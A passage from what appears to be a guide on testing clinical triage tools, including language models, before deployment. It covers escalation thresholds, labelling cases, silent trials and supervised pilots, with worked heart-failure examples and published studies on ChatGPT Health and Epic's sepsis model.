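Some symptoms are dangerous enough that a tool should escalate every patient who reports them. A red-flag rule for chest pain, for instance, sends any patient who mentions it to a clinician, whatever else she says. Clinicians choose these symptoms from guidelines and experience, so testing mainly checks whether the rule works on real speech. Testers should collect many of the ways patients describe chest pain, such as "tight" or "like someone sitting on me", and count how many trigger the rule. They should also run the rule over past check-ins to see how many patients it flags. Swollen ankles, for example, are so common in heart failure that a rule escalating every mention of them could fill the queue on its own.

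A numeric cut-off applies to a reading, such as weight, or to a risk score that software calculates from many readings. Testing cut-offs on past cases with known answers shows roughly how many more patients a cut-off of 1.5 kg would catch than one of 2 kg, and how many more false alarms it would raise. Clinicians can then choose the cut-off they prefer.

A language model judging the urgency of a patient's message produces a word like "urgent" or a paragraph of advice, so there is no single number to set as an escalation threshold. Asking the model to rate its confidence doesn't help much. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) collected 1,665 such ratings alongside the chatbots' decisions, and 95.6% of them were "high". The chatbots also reported high confidence for all 23 emergencies they placed in a less urgent category, so a rule that escalated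 every low-confidence answer would have caught none of them.

The same model can also give different answers to the same message. In an early test, *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT sorted 150 invented messages to a kidney clinic twice and got 140 right each time, but its errors changed. It recognised 46 of the 50 emergencies in the first round and 49 in the second, while the number of non-urgent messages it sorted correctly fell from 49 to 46. Answers can also vary with the wording of the instructions. *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* offers a way to measure both effects. It tested nine differently worded prompts on 391 simulated patients, ten times each, which produced 35,190 decisions.

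A hospital therefore has to validate the whole set-up, meaning the model version, its instructions, the form of its answers and the software that turns an answer into an escalation. Staff can make the model more cautious by rewriting the instructions, but they have to repeat the test to learn how much more cautious it has become. They can also create a crude adjustable threshold by running the model five times on each check-in and escalating if, say, at least two of the five answers are "urgent". This deals with random variation but does little about a mistake that the model makes every time.

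Many tools combine these methods. If the heart-failure tool escalates whenever a red-flag rule, the weight limit or the language model flags a patient, it catches at least as many patients who need escalation as the best of the three would alone, but it also raises every false alarm that any of them raises. The hospital should test the methods separately to find faults and together to see which cases will reach the queue.

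### Labelling the cases

Before anyone can count a tool's misses, clinicians have to decide which patients needed help. For the heart-failure tool, each of them reads a past check-in and decides whether a clinician should have contacted the patient the same day. They see only the information available at the time. They work separately, and they don't see the tool's output, because it could sway their labels and make the tool look more accurate than it is.

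Using hospital records, for example to count every patient who returned to hospital within a week, takes less work than reviewing each case. But this count would leave out a patient whose nurse noticed the problem and treated it in time, and it would include one who returned for an unrelated reason, such as a broken hip. Admissions are useful for finding cases to review, but they are a poor replacement for the review.

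The next step is to measure how far the clinicians agree. Simple percentages mislead when serious cases are rare. Suppose two nurses label the same 1,000 check-ins and each marks 20 as needing a clinician, but only 10 of these are the same. They agree on 980 check-ins, or 98%, although each nurse missed half of the cases that the other found. If they had marked 20 each at random, they would still have agreed about 96.1% of the time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

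kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The nurses' agreement, corrected for chance, is about 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They should discuss where they differed, rewrite the labelling instructions and try again on fresh cases. Perhaps one of them counted patients as needing escalation when they could safely have waited until morning.

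Some disputes will remain. In the disaster-triage study, two specialists labelled each case and a third settled disagreements. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), three physicians labelled 60 written cases and could give a case two neighbouring levels of urgency if both were reasonable, which they did for half of them. A hospital can combine these approaches by having a third clinician settle the label, keeping the disputed cases in the test and showing their results separately. Dropping them would make the tool look better than it is, since cases that divide clinicians are probably hard for software as well.

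High agreement does not prove that the labels are right. The three physicians in the ChatGPT Health study reached a kappa of 0.90, but they worked from the same set of guidelines, which one of them had compiled. The three clinicians who labelled home readings for AnsibleHealth's AI agent all agreed on only 43% of them. This low agreement may have more to do with how ambiguous real readings are than with the clinicians.

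### Weighing a missed case against a false alarm

Once the hospital has labelled cases, it can compare threshold settings. The table shows two possible settings for the heart-failure tool, assuming that a nurse spends six minutes on each escalation. The tool handles 1,000 check-ins a day, and in 20 of them the patient needs same-day contact.

| Each day | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 95% |
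| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Patients caught, of 20 | 18 | 19 |
| Patients missed | 2 | 1 |
| Over-escalations, of 980 | 98 | 196 |
| Total escalations | 116 | 215 |
| Positive predictive value | about 16% | about 9% |
| Nurse time | 11.6 hours | 21.5 hours |

Setting B catches one more patient a day and sends 98 more people to a nurse unnecessarily. It is the better choice if clinicians consider a missed case at least 98 times as bad as a false alarm. For a disease that can kill, many would accept that exchange, because a false alarm takes a few minutes and a phone call. But finding each extra patient takes 9.9 hours of nursing time, or about 3,600 hours a year for 365 patients. A hospital might do more good by using those hours to visit its frailest patients at home.

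The harm from a miss also depends on whether the tool catches the problem soon afterwards. The tool checks on patients every day, so it has another chance on Wednesday to catch a patient it missed on Tuesday. Setting A would probably miss the same patient two days running more often than the 1% expected if misses were independent, because a patient who describes her breathlessness in words the tool doesn't recognise will tend to use the same words the next day.

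So far the comparison assumes that a nurse reads every escalation the same day. The hospital has one nurse on the queue from 8 am to 8 pm, and at six minutes each she can deal with 120 cases. Setting A fits, barely. If all 116 cases arrive at 8 am, the last patient hears from her at 7.36 in the evening. (At ten minutes a case, setting A would already need a second nurse.)

Setting B has higher sensitivity, but by the third day it is far worse for patients than the setting it replaced. On the first day, the same nurse reaches 120 of the 215 patients. If the serious cases are scattered evenly through the queue, she speaks to about 11 of the 19 the tool caught, and the other eight wait overnight. On the second day she starts with the 95 left over and has time for only 25 new patients, of whom two on average are serious. On the third day the backlog takes up her whole shift, and nobody who checks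 in that morning gets a call before night.

A second nurse would solve this, and sorting the queue by risk would mostly solve it too. If the tool produces a score, the nurse can start with the highest scores and will reach the 116 patients that setting A would have flagged before the rest. Sorting is not possible if the tool gives only a yes or a no, and a sorted queue still needs a limit on how long anyone near the bottom can wait.

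A small test would also leave the figures in the table less certain than they look. If the hospital tested the two settings on a single day's check-ins, the whole difference in sensitivity would come from one patient. If a setting catches 18 of 20 serious cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 68% to 99%. With 200 serious cases, the range for setting A would narrow to roughly 85% to 94%, but at 20 serious cases a day, the hospital would have to label 10,000 check-ins to find that many. It can reduce that number by deliberately including a larger share of check-ins that came shortly before an admission or an urgent call, provided that it then reweights the results to match everyday proportions.

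The group choosing the setting should include the signatory and the nurse who runs the queue. Before seeing any results, they should write down the lowest sensitivity they will accept and the longest queue they can staff, because people can easily talk themselves into accepting whatever the tool achieves. After choosing a setting on one group of cases, they should check it on another group they kept aside, because the setting that scored best may have done so partly by luck.

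Then they lock the threshold, along with the model and its instructions. The locked threshold must still be tested on live data. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* (van der Vegt, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) reviewed algorithms that predict when hospital patients will deteriorate. Four studies reported results from both old records and a silent trial, and in all four at least one measure of accuracy was lower in the silent trial.

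### Testing a language model: the ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to give health guidance to the public, including advice on how soon to see a clinician. Within days, a Mount Sinai team led by Ramaswamy tested how well it judged urgency. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood results. For each of these 60 cases, they wrote 16 variants that differed in the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the text included a comment such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious. In each of the 960 responses, the chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now.

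It did best in the middle of the range. When the right answer was to see a doctor within weeks, it was correct 93% of the time. In emergencies, it recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 responses, an under-triage rate of 52%. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, which corresponds to a missed escalation. For non-urgent problems, it was overcautious, recommending more urgent care than necessary in 83 of 128 responses.

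The 64 emergency responses came from four written cases, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one version, the chatbot mentioned rising carbon dioxide as an early warning sign but discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. When the team added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, the chatbot under-triaged none of them in 128 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that it recognises classic emergencies but struggles when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. That would be a serious weakness in a heart-failure tool, since fluid builds up over days.

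Two further results are relevant to testing a threshold. In borderline cases, adding a friend's or relative's comment raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. One patient who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills got a crisis-line message in all 16 variants of the symptoms-only case, but in none of the 16 that also listed normal blood results. Normal blood results should make no difference to a red flag as obvious as suicidal thoughts. A hospital can look for this kind of fault by adding harmless details to check-ins that correctly set off a red-flag rule and running them again.

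The study drew reasonable criticism before and after it appeared. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer thought the prompts were unlike what a real patient would write, and objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variations hardly change the output. The Mount Sinai team replied to the first point that they needed standard wording to isolate the effect of each change. They also added the textbook emergencies and described the work as a stress test. According to *ChatGPT Health 'Under-Triaged' Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*, a news report reposted by Word & Brown, OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect typical use because the company intends people to have a follow-up exchange with the tool.

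Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, reran the 60 cases in their standard form on six other models. The models under-triaged the four emergency cases 17% of the time with the original prompt, which required a letter from A to D. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's language and let the models answer freely, but was 21% when they kept the patient's language and asked for a letter again.

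Much of the gap came from scoring. A typical free answer to the ketoacidosis case told the patient to check her glucose and ketones, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or she could not take them. Two language models acting as judges scored this as "within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as an error. A physician who audited a sample of answers thought that level appropriate for the two emergency answers in the sample, and also doubted that the asthma case needed the emergency department at all. Ramaswamy and colleagues, however, maintain that no experienced clinician would delay care for either condition.

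Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their retest does not show that it triages safely. They also acknowledge that each format produced new answers, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. But their results make it hard to treat 52% as a general error rate for AI triage. The 52% comes from two illnesses, and clinicians disagree about the one that produced most of the errors.

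Hospitals face a practical difficulty because advice such as "get seen today, or go to emergency if it gets worse" has to become either an entry in the nurse's queue or a closed check-in. The test should count which of these happened, whatever the tool wrote to the patient. It should also let the tool ask its usual follow-up questions and answer them from a script, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend.

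Newer models do not remove the need for this testing. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. Of the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged four, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven. Even the best of these results could be worse with real patients. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, describes a randomised study in which a language model on its own gave accurate triage advice, but accuracy dropped sharply when ordinary people supplied the information. Some left out details and others misread the reply. This is a good reason to build the test from patients' own check-ins.

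### Included Health's risk tiers

Included Health, which piloted its chat assistant under supervision, uses a classifier it trained on 200 earlier chats to sort patients' queries into standard, high-risk and emergency tiers. The company reports that the new classifier cut the number of standard-risk queries going straight to human staff by 65%.

A fall like that frees staff for other patients, but a tool can achieve it just by escalating less. The number of serious cases that stopped reaching a person matters more. Included Health reports that its guardrail failed to trigger in 1.7% of high-risk cases, and says the assistant still gave those patients accurate guidance and directed them to suitable care. This is encouraging, but the company's summary doesn't give the number of high-risk cases. If there were 60, 1.7% would be a single patient. The training set of 200 chats is small. If one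 in 20 were an emergency, it would contain only ten emergencies.

### Why a vendor's default needs a local check

Hospitals that buy a tool often get a suggested threshold with it. The best-documented case of how this can go wrong involves sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scored hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

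Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, they reported an area under the curve of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) summarises the earlier findings as showing that, at standard alert settings, the model caught 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

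Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. The disagreement was partly about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis from billing codes, which he considered imprecise and of little clinical meaning. Buyers should therefore ask what a vendor counted as a case when it calculated its accuracy figure.

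Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis and can train it on a hospital's own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own records. The area under the curve was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the new version outperformed the old one at all four. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases differed a great deal among the systems.

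| Health system | Score that catches 60% of cases | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% |

If Michigan had copied Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and its doctors would have seen no warning on the screen. These results may also somewhat overstate how well the alerts worked. Staff could see the alerts, which may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. The researchers also did not count patients with untreated sepsis as cases.

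Local routines matter as much as local patients. The model's scores in the first hour are reliable only with a blood count, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis cases met the definition before the blood count was available. A heart-failure tool would have a similar problem if it closed check-ins at 9 am but many patients weighed themselves at 10 am.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned version at three hospitals near Boston, using the score of 25 that Epic recommends for a first evaluation. When each hospital stay was counted once, the model caught 62% of sepsis cases, and 14.5% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and clinicians deal with individual alerts. When the scores were assessed hour by hour, only about 4% of positive predictions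 were correct, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

Before testing the heart-failure tool, the hospital should decide whether to count patients or check-ins. If it counts each patient once, a Friday escalation for someone who needed help on Tuesday counts as a success. Counting each check-in separately reveals the delay. The Boston team also simulated muting alerts for eight hours after each one, a common way to reduce the burden on staff. The area under the curve for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, which the team thinks happened because early false alarms muted later, correct ones. The hospital should therefore test any muting rule together with the threshold.

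### Patient groups and languages

A threshold that works well on average can fail a particular group. In the Boston study, the cut-off of 25 caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34, even though the area under the curve was higher for the younger group (0.87 compared with 0.75). The model ranked young patients well, but their scores were low overall, and most of those with sepsis never reached 25. Wong and colleagues checked their four health systems for unfair differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity and found no major ones beyond those that followed how common sepsis was, but they compared areas under the curve, which would not reveal this problem. A hospital needs to know the sensitivity for each group at the threshold it will use.

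It could then set a lower cut-off for younger patients. The Boston model raised false alarms in under 1% of young patients without sepsis, so there was room to lower the cut-off without causing too many. The 2 kg limit in the heart-failure tool should get the same scrutiny, because 2 kg is 4% of the body weight of a 50 kg woman but less than 2% of that of a 110 kg man. If fluid gain rises with body size, the tool will flag the woman later in her illness than the man.

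Small numbers make such checks difficult. The ChatGPT Health study found no significant difference in under-triage between Black and white patients, but its data were compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less for Black patients to 14 points more. A test that small provides very weak reassurance. As a rule of thumb, a tool that misses none of 30 serious cases could still have a true miss rate as high as 10%. The hospital should report the number of serious cases in each group next to the sensitivity, so that the signatory can see which groups have too little evidence.

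The hospital needs to test the tool separately in each language. Testing it on English phrases translated into Spanish would show only that it can handle translations. The hospital needs phrases from Spanish-speaking patients, a speech recogniser that works with their accents, and clinicians who can label the check-ins in Spanish. Published evidence can't yet replace these tests. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) lists use in languages other than English among the subjects the team plans to study. Until the hospital has enough Spanish check-ins to set a threshold, a nurse can keep phoning those patients.

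## Testing the tool without letting it affect care

So far the heart-failure tool and its locked threshold have been tested only on old records. The next step is a silent trial on current patients. The definition in *STEP* (2026), which describes software for running such trials in pathology, also requires a frozen system, meaning nobody adjusts the model during the trial. The trial shows the hospital whether the tool still works when data arrive late, incomplete or in an unexpected form.

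### A kidney model that failed on live patients

Researchers at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto built a model to read ultrasound scans of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Some cases clear up without treatment, and the model predicted which children would need surgery for an obstruction. The team had 1,643 kidney scans from 294 children and held back a fifth of the scans for testing. On those, the model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.90, meaning that, given one scan from a child who needed surgery and one from a child who didn't, it ranked them correctly nine times in ten.

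*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team ran the model silently on 523 new scans from August to December 2020. The AUC was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model flagged every kidney as obstructed, so its sensitivity was 100%, and checking only for missed cases would not have revealed the problem.

The team considered three possible causes. The new patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), a larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The original scans were JPEG files, but the new ones were PNG files. When the team saved the new scans as JPEGs before running the model, the AUC rose to 0.85.

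*AI as an intervention* (Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that comparing the two populations before the silent trial could have saved time and resources. That is probably right, but only if the comparison included the files. Comparing the patients alone would have pointed to age and side, which explained very little. The heart-failure tool could fail for equally mundane reasons, for instance if some scales sent pounds instead of kilograms, or if the database stored a blank answer about breathlessness as "no".

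The team had found the repair by experimenting on those 523 scans, so they needed other scans to test it. They retrained the model on the old and new data and ran a second silent trial on another 711 scans, where the AUC was 0.91.

The model's AUC had recovered in the second silent trial, but its specificity was 54%, compared with 69% in the original test. It caught 97% of obstructed kidneys, but it would also have flagged about 290 of the 636 unobstructed ones, and roughly four in five flags would have been wrong. The team had aimed for 90% sensitivity, so the threshold was more cautious than they intended. A hospital in this position should reset the threshold and test it again.

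The subgroup results also need checking. Kwong and colleagues say specificity was above 50% in every group, but by their own figures it was 48% for children with swelling on the left. Sensitivity for girls was 100%, based on six obstructed scans.

### Setting up the trial

For the invented heart-failure tool, suppose 1,000 patients already fill in a short form and weigh themselves each morning, and nurses phone anyone whose results worry them. During the silent trial, the nurses carry on as before. The tool receives the same forms and weights, decides whether to escalate each patient, and stores its decisions where the nurses can't see them.

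The tool needs the live data feed during testing. If an engineer exports each day's data in the evening and runs the tool overnight, a weight that arrived at noon will look as though it had been available at 9 am. Van der Vegt and colleagues reviewed projects to predict deterioration in hospital patients. Four projects reported that late data entry delayed predictions, and three found major differences between their old data and the live data.

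Freezing the tool during a silent trial is harder when it uses a language model, because the supplier may replace the model. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new versions and organisations rewrite their prompts. If either happens during the trial, the hospital should report the results for each version separately. A silent trial also makes it easy to measure how much the model's answers to the same form vary, since the tool can process each form five times without sending anyone the replies.

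Hiding the tool's output from clinicians protects the measurement as well as the patient. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem that arises once clinicians act on a model's predictions. If a sepsis warning prompts early treatment and the patient does well, the data make a high-risk patient look low-risk. The silent trial may therefore be the hospital's last chance to see what happens to flagged patients under ordinary care.

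The hospital also needs to establish which patients needed help. Some predictions can be checked against recorded outcomes without extra work. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which a model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions and the team compared its predictions with the actual stays. But it takes judgement to decide whether a heart-failure patient needed a call on Tuesday, and a record of whom the nurses called isn't enough, because they may have missed people too. Clinicians therefore have to label the live records as they labelled the old ones.

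Reviewers can't read every record, but they must read some of those the tool didn't flag, or they will never find a miss. At the setting that flags 116 patients a day, they might read all 116 records and a random 100 of the other 884. If the tool misses two patients a day, they would find about 14 misses in 60 days, each representing roughly nine among all the unflagged patients. Even after two months of reading 216 records a day, the plausible range would be fairly wide, from 1.1 to 3.5 misses a day, which puts sensitivity between about 84% and 94%.

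### How long to run it

In van der Vegt and colleagues' review, silent phases lasted from about two weeks to ten months and averaged 4.4 months. Live trials lasted from one month to two years and averaged 10.1 months. These figures describe what teams did and are poor evidence of how long a phase needs to be. Of the four projects that reported fewer hospital deaths, three had run a silent phase, and these phases averaged only about 2.7 months.

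The number of serious cases in the smallest group that matters is a better guide to how long the trial should run. Suppose one of the heart-failure tool's 20 serious cases a day is a patient under 50. The hospital would have 60 serious cases overall by the third day, but it would need two months to collect 60 from patients under 50. The time of year also matters, because a trial in July will not show what happens to the queue during a January flu outbreak.

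The hospital should set the test's end date before the test begins. Otherwise someone will be tempted to stop after two weeks of good results, or to extend the test until the results are good.

### When the hidden output shows a patient in danger

Suppose a patient's scale sends a weight on Saturday that is 4 kg higher than Thursday's. Nurses won't read it until Monday. The tool flags her within seconds, but the flag goes into a file that nobody treating her can see.

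Leaving the flagged patient until Monday to protect the data would be indefensible. But acting on every flag would end the silent trial, and the flags may be worthless, as they were in Toronto, where the model would have marked every child for surgery. The hospital has to write a rule for such cases into the protocol before the trial begins.

One workable rule is to have a clinician outside the care team review a short list of hidden flags every day, including weekends. She phones the ward or the patient if the readings behind a flag would alarm any clinician. She would call about a weight gain of 4 kg in two days, but not about a high risk score with unremarkable readings, because nobody yet knows whether the score means anything. The analysts label the cases she calls about based on what was known before the call. They keep these patients in the results because dropping them would remove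 the kind of case the tool is supposed to catch.

If the reviewer has to step in every weekend, the hospital has learned that nobody reads Saturday's weights. It should fix that straight away, whatever it decides about the tool.

Some silent trials have no such reviewer. When Bramley and colleagues tested chest X-ray software in Greater Manchester, they anonymised the data and examined the output afterwards. Doing without a reviewer is easier to defend there, because each X-ray still went through the usual reporting, than it would be for weight readings taken at home that nobody else was going to look at for two days.

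*Transforming sepsis management* points out that silent deployment complicates informed consent and equipoise, the genuine uncertainty about which option is better. This uncertainty justifies giving patients different care in a trial, but it shrinks as results come in. A hospital that already has good evidence that the tool's flags are right will find it hard to justify hiding them for another six months.

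In the United States, according to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent studies typically qualify for a faster form of ethics review, but the review board must still decide whether the software is a medical device. Even where the rules don't require individual consent, telling patients about the study takes little effort. Kwong and colleagues surveyed families after clinic visits, and 68% of the 44 who replied supported the use of AI in their care. Those who didn't were worried that it would replace contact with the doctor, or felt that they knew too little about it. It is better to hear these concerns before the tool affects care.

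### What published silent trials leave out

In a 2026 *Nature Health* paper, Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues reviewed silent trials from around the world. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises their findings that no formal guidelines exist and that teams vary hugely in how they run the trials and what they measure. Some teams reported technical measures with little clinical use, while others reported the bare minimum and gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting.

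Some of those teams may have checked more than they published. Even so, a buyer learns almost nothing from a vendor's statement that its tool "passed a silent trial". McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, argue that a silent trial can also test data security, how well the tool fits staff's work, the choice of risk thresholds, and fairness to local patient groups. They belong to a consortium that is writing guidance on silent trials, and McCradden would like such trials to become mandatory. A buyer can already use their list to ask the vendor which of these it examined and what it found.

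In the Manchester trial, the software ran silently in June and July 2024 on 13,802 X-rays requested by family doctors. With the list of findings that the clinicians eventually chose, it would have moved 2,987 of them up the queue, or about 50 a day. This directly measured the extra urgent work using ordinary patients' X-rays, and the result went into the hospitals' safety case.

The trial did not measure missed cancers. Nobody established which of the 13,802 patients had cancer, partly because of the work involved. The sensitivity figure came from 1,282 older X-rays of patients with known cancer. When Bramley and colleagues varied their assumed cancer rate from 0.5% to 2%, the estimated specificity stayed between 78.7% and 79.9%. That is reassuring about false alarms, but this analysis couldn't have revealed a fall in sensitivity on live data like the one van der Vegt and colleagues found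 in other projects.

### Why a conversation cannot be silent

Software can read an X-ray in the background without changing the image, but a patient on a check-in call hears the tool's questions, which are part of its output. If she tells the tool that she is breathless, she may reasonably believe that she has told the hospital. This is why the Dutch study of Dora only came close to being a silent trial.

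Language models can run silently when they assist staff. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes AI Consult, which shows alerts to clinicians at Penda, a Kenyan primary care provider. Penda randomly chose half the clinicians in each clinic to see the alerts. For the rest, the tool ran in the background and recorded the alerts they would have seen, so the two groups could be compared. These clinicians could do their work without the tool, but a model that makes check-in calls can't run silently because the calls wouldn't happen without it.

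The hospital can therefore test the heart-failure tool's decisions on forms and weights silently, but it needs substitutes for the conversation.

| Substitute | How it works | What it fails to test |
|---|---|---|
| Replayed transcripts | The tool reads past calls between nurses and patients and decides whether to escalate | Whether the tool would have asked the right questions |
| Simulated patients | A second language model plays a patient from a written case | How real patients speak, and what they forget or conceal |
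| Clinicians playing patients | Staff phone the tool and act out cases | How people without medical training describe an illness |
| Drafts that only staff see | The tool drafts a reply to a real message, but staff send their own | How the patient would respond to the tool's reply |

Replayed transcripts make the tool look better than it is because they include answers that the nurse's skill drew out. For example, a nurse hears a patient pause for breath and asks how he slept, and he says that he spent the night in a chair. The tool escalates when it reads that answer, but it might never have asked the question. Testers can partly correct for this by cutting the transcript just before the nurse's question and having clinicians judge what the tool asks next. They can't continue the conversation from there, because the transcript has no answer to a question that the nurse didn't ask.

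Simulated patients can make thousands of calls overnight, and testers can change one detail at a time. Each call is based on a written case, which supplies the right answer as long as the simulator sticks to it. The simulator may sometimes leave out a symptom it was supposed to mention, so someone has to read the transcripts of apparent misses before counting them against the tool. By default, language models tend to give fuller and more orderly answers than people do, so the simulator's instructions should include patients who say "fine" to everything, contradict themselves or hand the phone to a husband. It is also sensible to run the simulator on a different company's model from the tool's, in case the tool handles its own model's phrasing better than a real patient's.

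Simulated patients are still not good predictors of real ones, who may leave out details or misread the reply, as people did in the randomised study that Ranji describes.

Clinicians acting as patients can test the tool with real voices and bad phone lines, and they are good at inventing difficult cases, but they know too much. A heart-failure nurse knows that waking up breathless at night is a warning sign, so she will mention it, while a patient may say only that she's tired. Volunteers from a patient group, given the story in everyday words and without the diagnosis, would be more realistic. Either approach will produce only a small number of cases, so even if the tool misses none of 100 acted emergencies, its true miss rate on such cases could still be about 3%.

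Tools that answer written messages can be tested by having them draft replies to real patient messages. The test remains silent only if staff can't see the draft until they have sent their own reply. Seeing the draft while they write can influence what they say, which turns the test into a pilot. Drafts also test only a single reply, so if the tool would have asked a question where the nurse gave advice, nobody learns what the patient would have answered.

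A hospital should use several of these methods, because one may reveal a fault that another misses. It should still expect surprises in the pilot, as happened with Included Health's chat assistant.

### Before the first patient

*Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* (2026) states that a successful silent deployment does not by itself justify going live. The clinician who signs off on the tool still has to decide whether it should, and she should review four things before deciding.

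**Complete data.** She needs to know what share of forms and weights arrives before the tool makes its decision, and what the tool does without them. If 12% of weights are missing at 9 am, the tool assesses 120 patients a day without the reading that nurses rely on most. It should request a missing weight or escalate the case, and never treat the missing weight as normal. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* recommends also counting how often a model is used on patients it cannot support. For the heart-failure tool, these might include people on dialysis, whose weight can swing by 2 kg between sessions for reasons unrelated to heart failure.

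The signatory should see the daily escalation counts for the whole trial, including the worst day, and not just the average, to judge whether staff can clear the queue. One nurse can handle 120 escalations a day, so if the average is 116, she will fall behind on many ordinary days and probably every Monday. Most projects in van der Vegt and colleagues' review set their thresholds to produce a manageable 3 to 10 alerts a day per 100 patients. The heart-failure tool would produce 11.6, for patients who are at home rather than on a ward.

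The silent trial should have added live cases to the data behind each patient group's sensitivity figure. If a group still has too few cases to judge, its patients can stay with the nurses for now.

Engineers need to find the cause of each fault, repair it, and retest the tool on data that arrived after the repair, as in Toronto's second silent trial. They often find the last fault close to the planned launch date, when everyone is keen to start. If they repair the weight feed in the final week, for example, the hospital will have at most a week of evidence on the repaired tool, so it should delay the launch.

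## Running a pilot in which a physician reviews every escalation

During the silent trial, nurses still decided which patients to phone. In the supervised pilot, the heart-failure tool makes that decision for a small group of patients. If the tool escalates a check-in, a nurse phones the patient and a physician reviews the case, but no nurse calls if the tool closes it.

Suppose the hospital starts with 100 patients. At setting A, which has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the tool will escalate about 12 of them a day, and one physician can review those alongside other work. The signatory should approve a written protocol before the first patient joins. The times and limits here for the heart-failure tool are invented, and a hospital would have to choose its own.

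### Who takes part

The pilot should enroll a narrower group of patients than the sign-off allows. It might exclude people on dialysis, people who cannot stand on a scale, and anyone whose doctor wants a nurse to phone every day regardless.

Staff need to check these exclusions more than once. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, Google's experimental system for interviewing patients by text chat, at a primary care practice in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment while a physician watched. The team excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints, but one of each still reached the chat because the reason on file for the visit was not what the patient wanted to discuss. A patient could also become ineligible during the pilot. If a heart-failure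 patient started dialysis in her third week, someone would have to notice and remove her.

The hospital should also record which patients it leaves out of the pilot and why. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, tested Dora, the telephone assistant for cataract patients, at two English hospital trusts. The eligible patients they did not recruit included 28 with hearing problems, 22 with language difficulties, 10 with cognitive problems and 9 without their own phone. A hospital may later add such patients without noticing that its pilot provided no evidence about them.

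Before they consent, patients need to know that software will decide each day whether a clinician calls, and that their answers may go unread if the software closes the check-in. They also need to know how to reach a nurse and that they can leave the pilot without losing any care.

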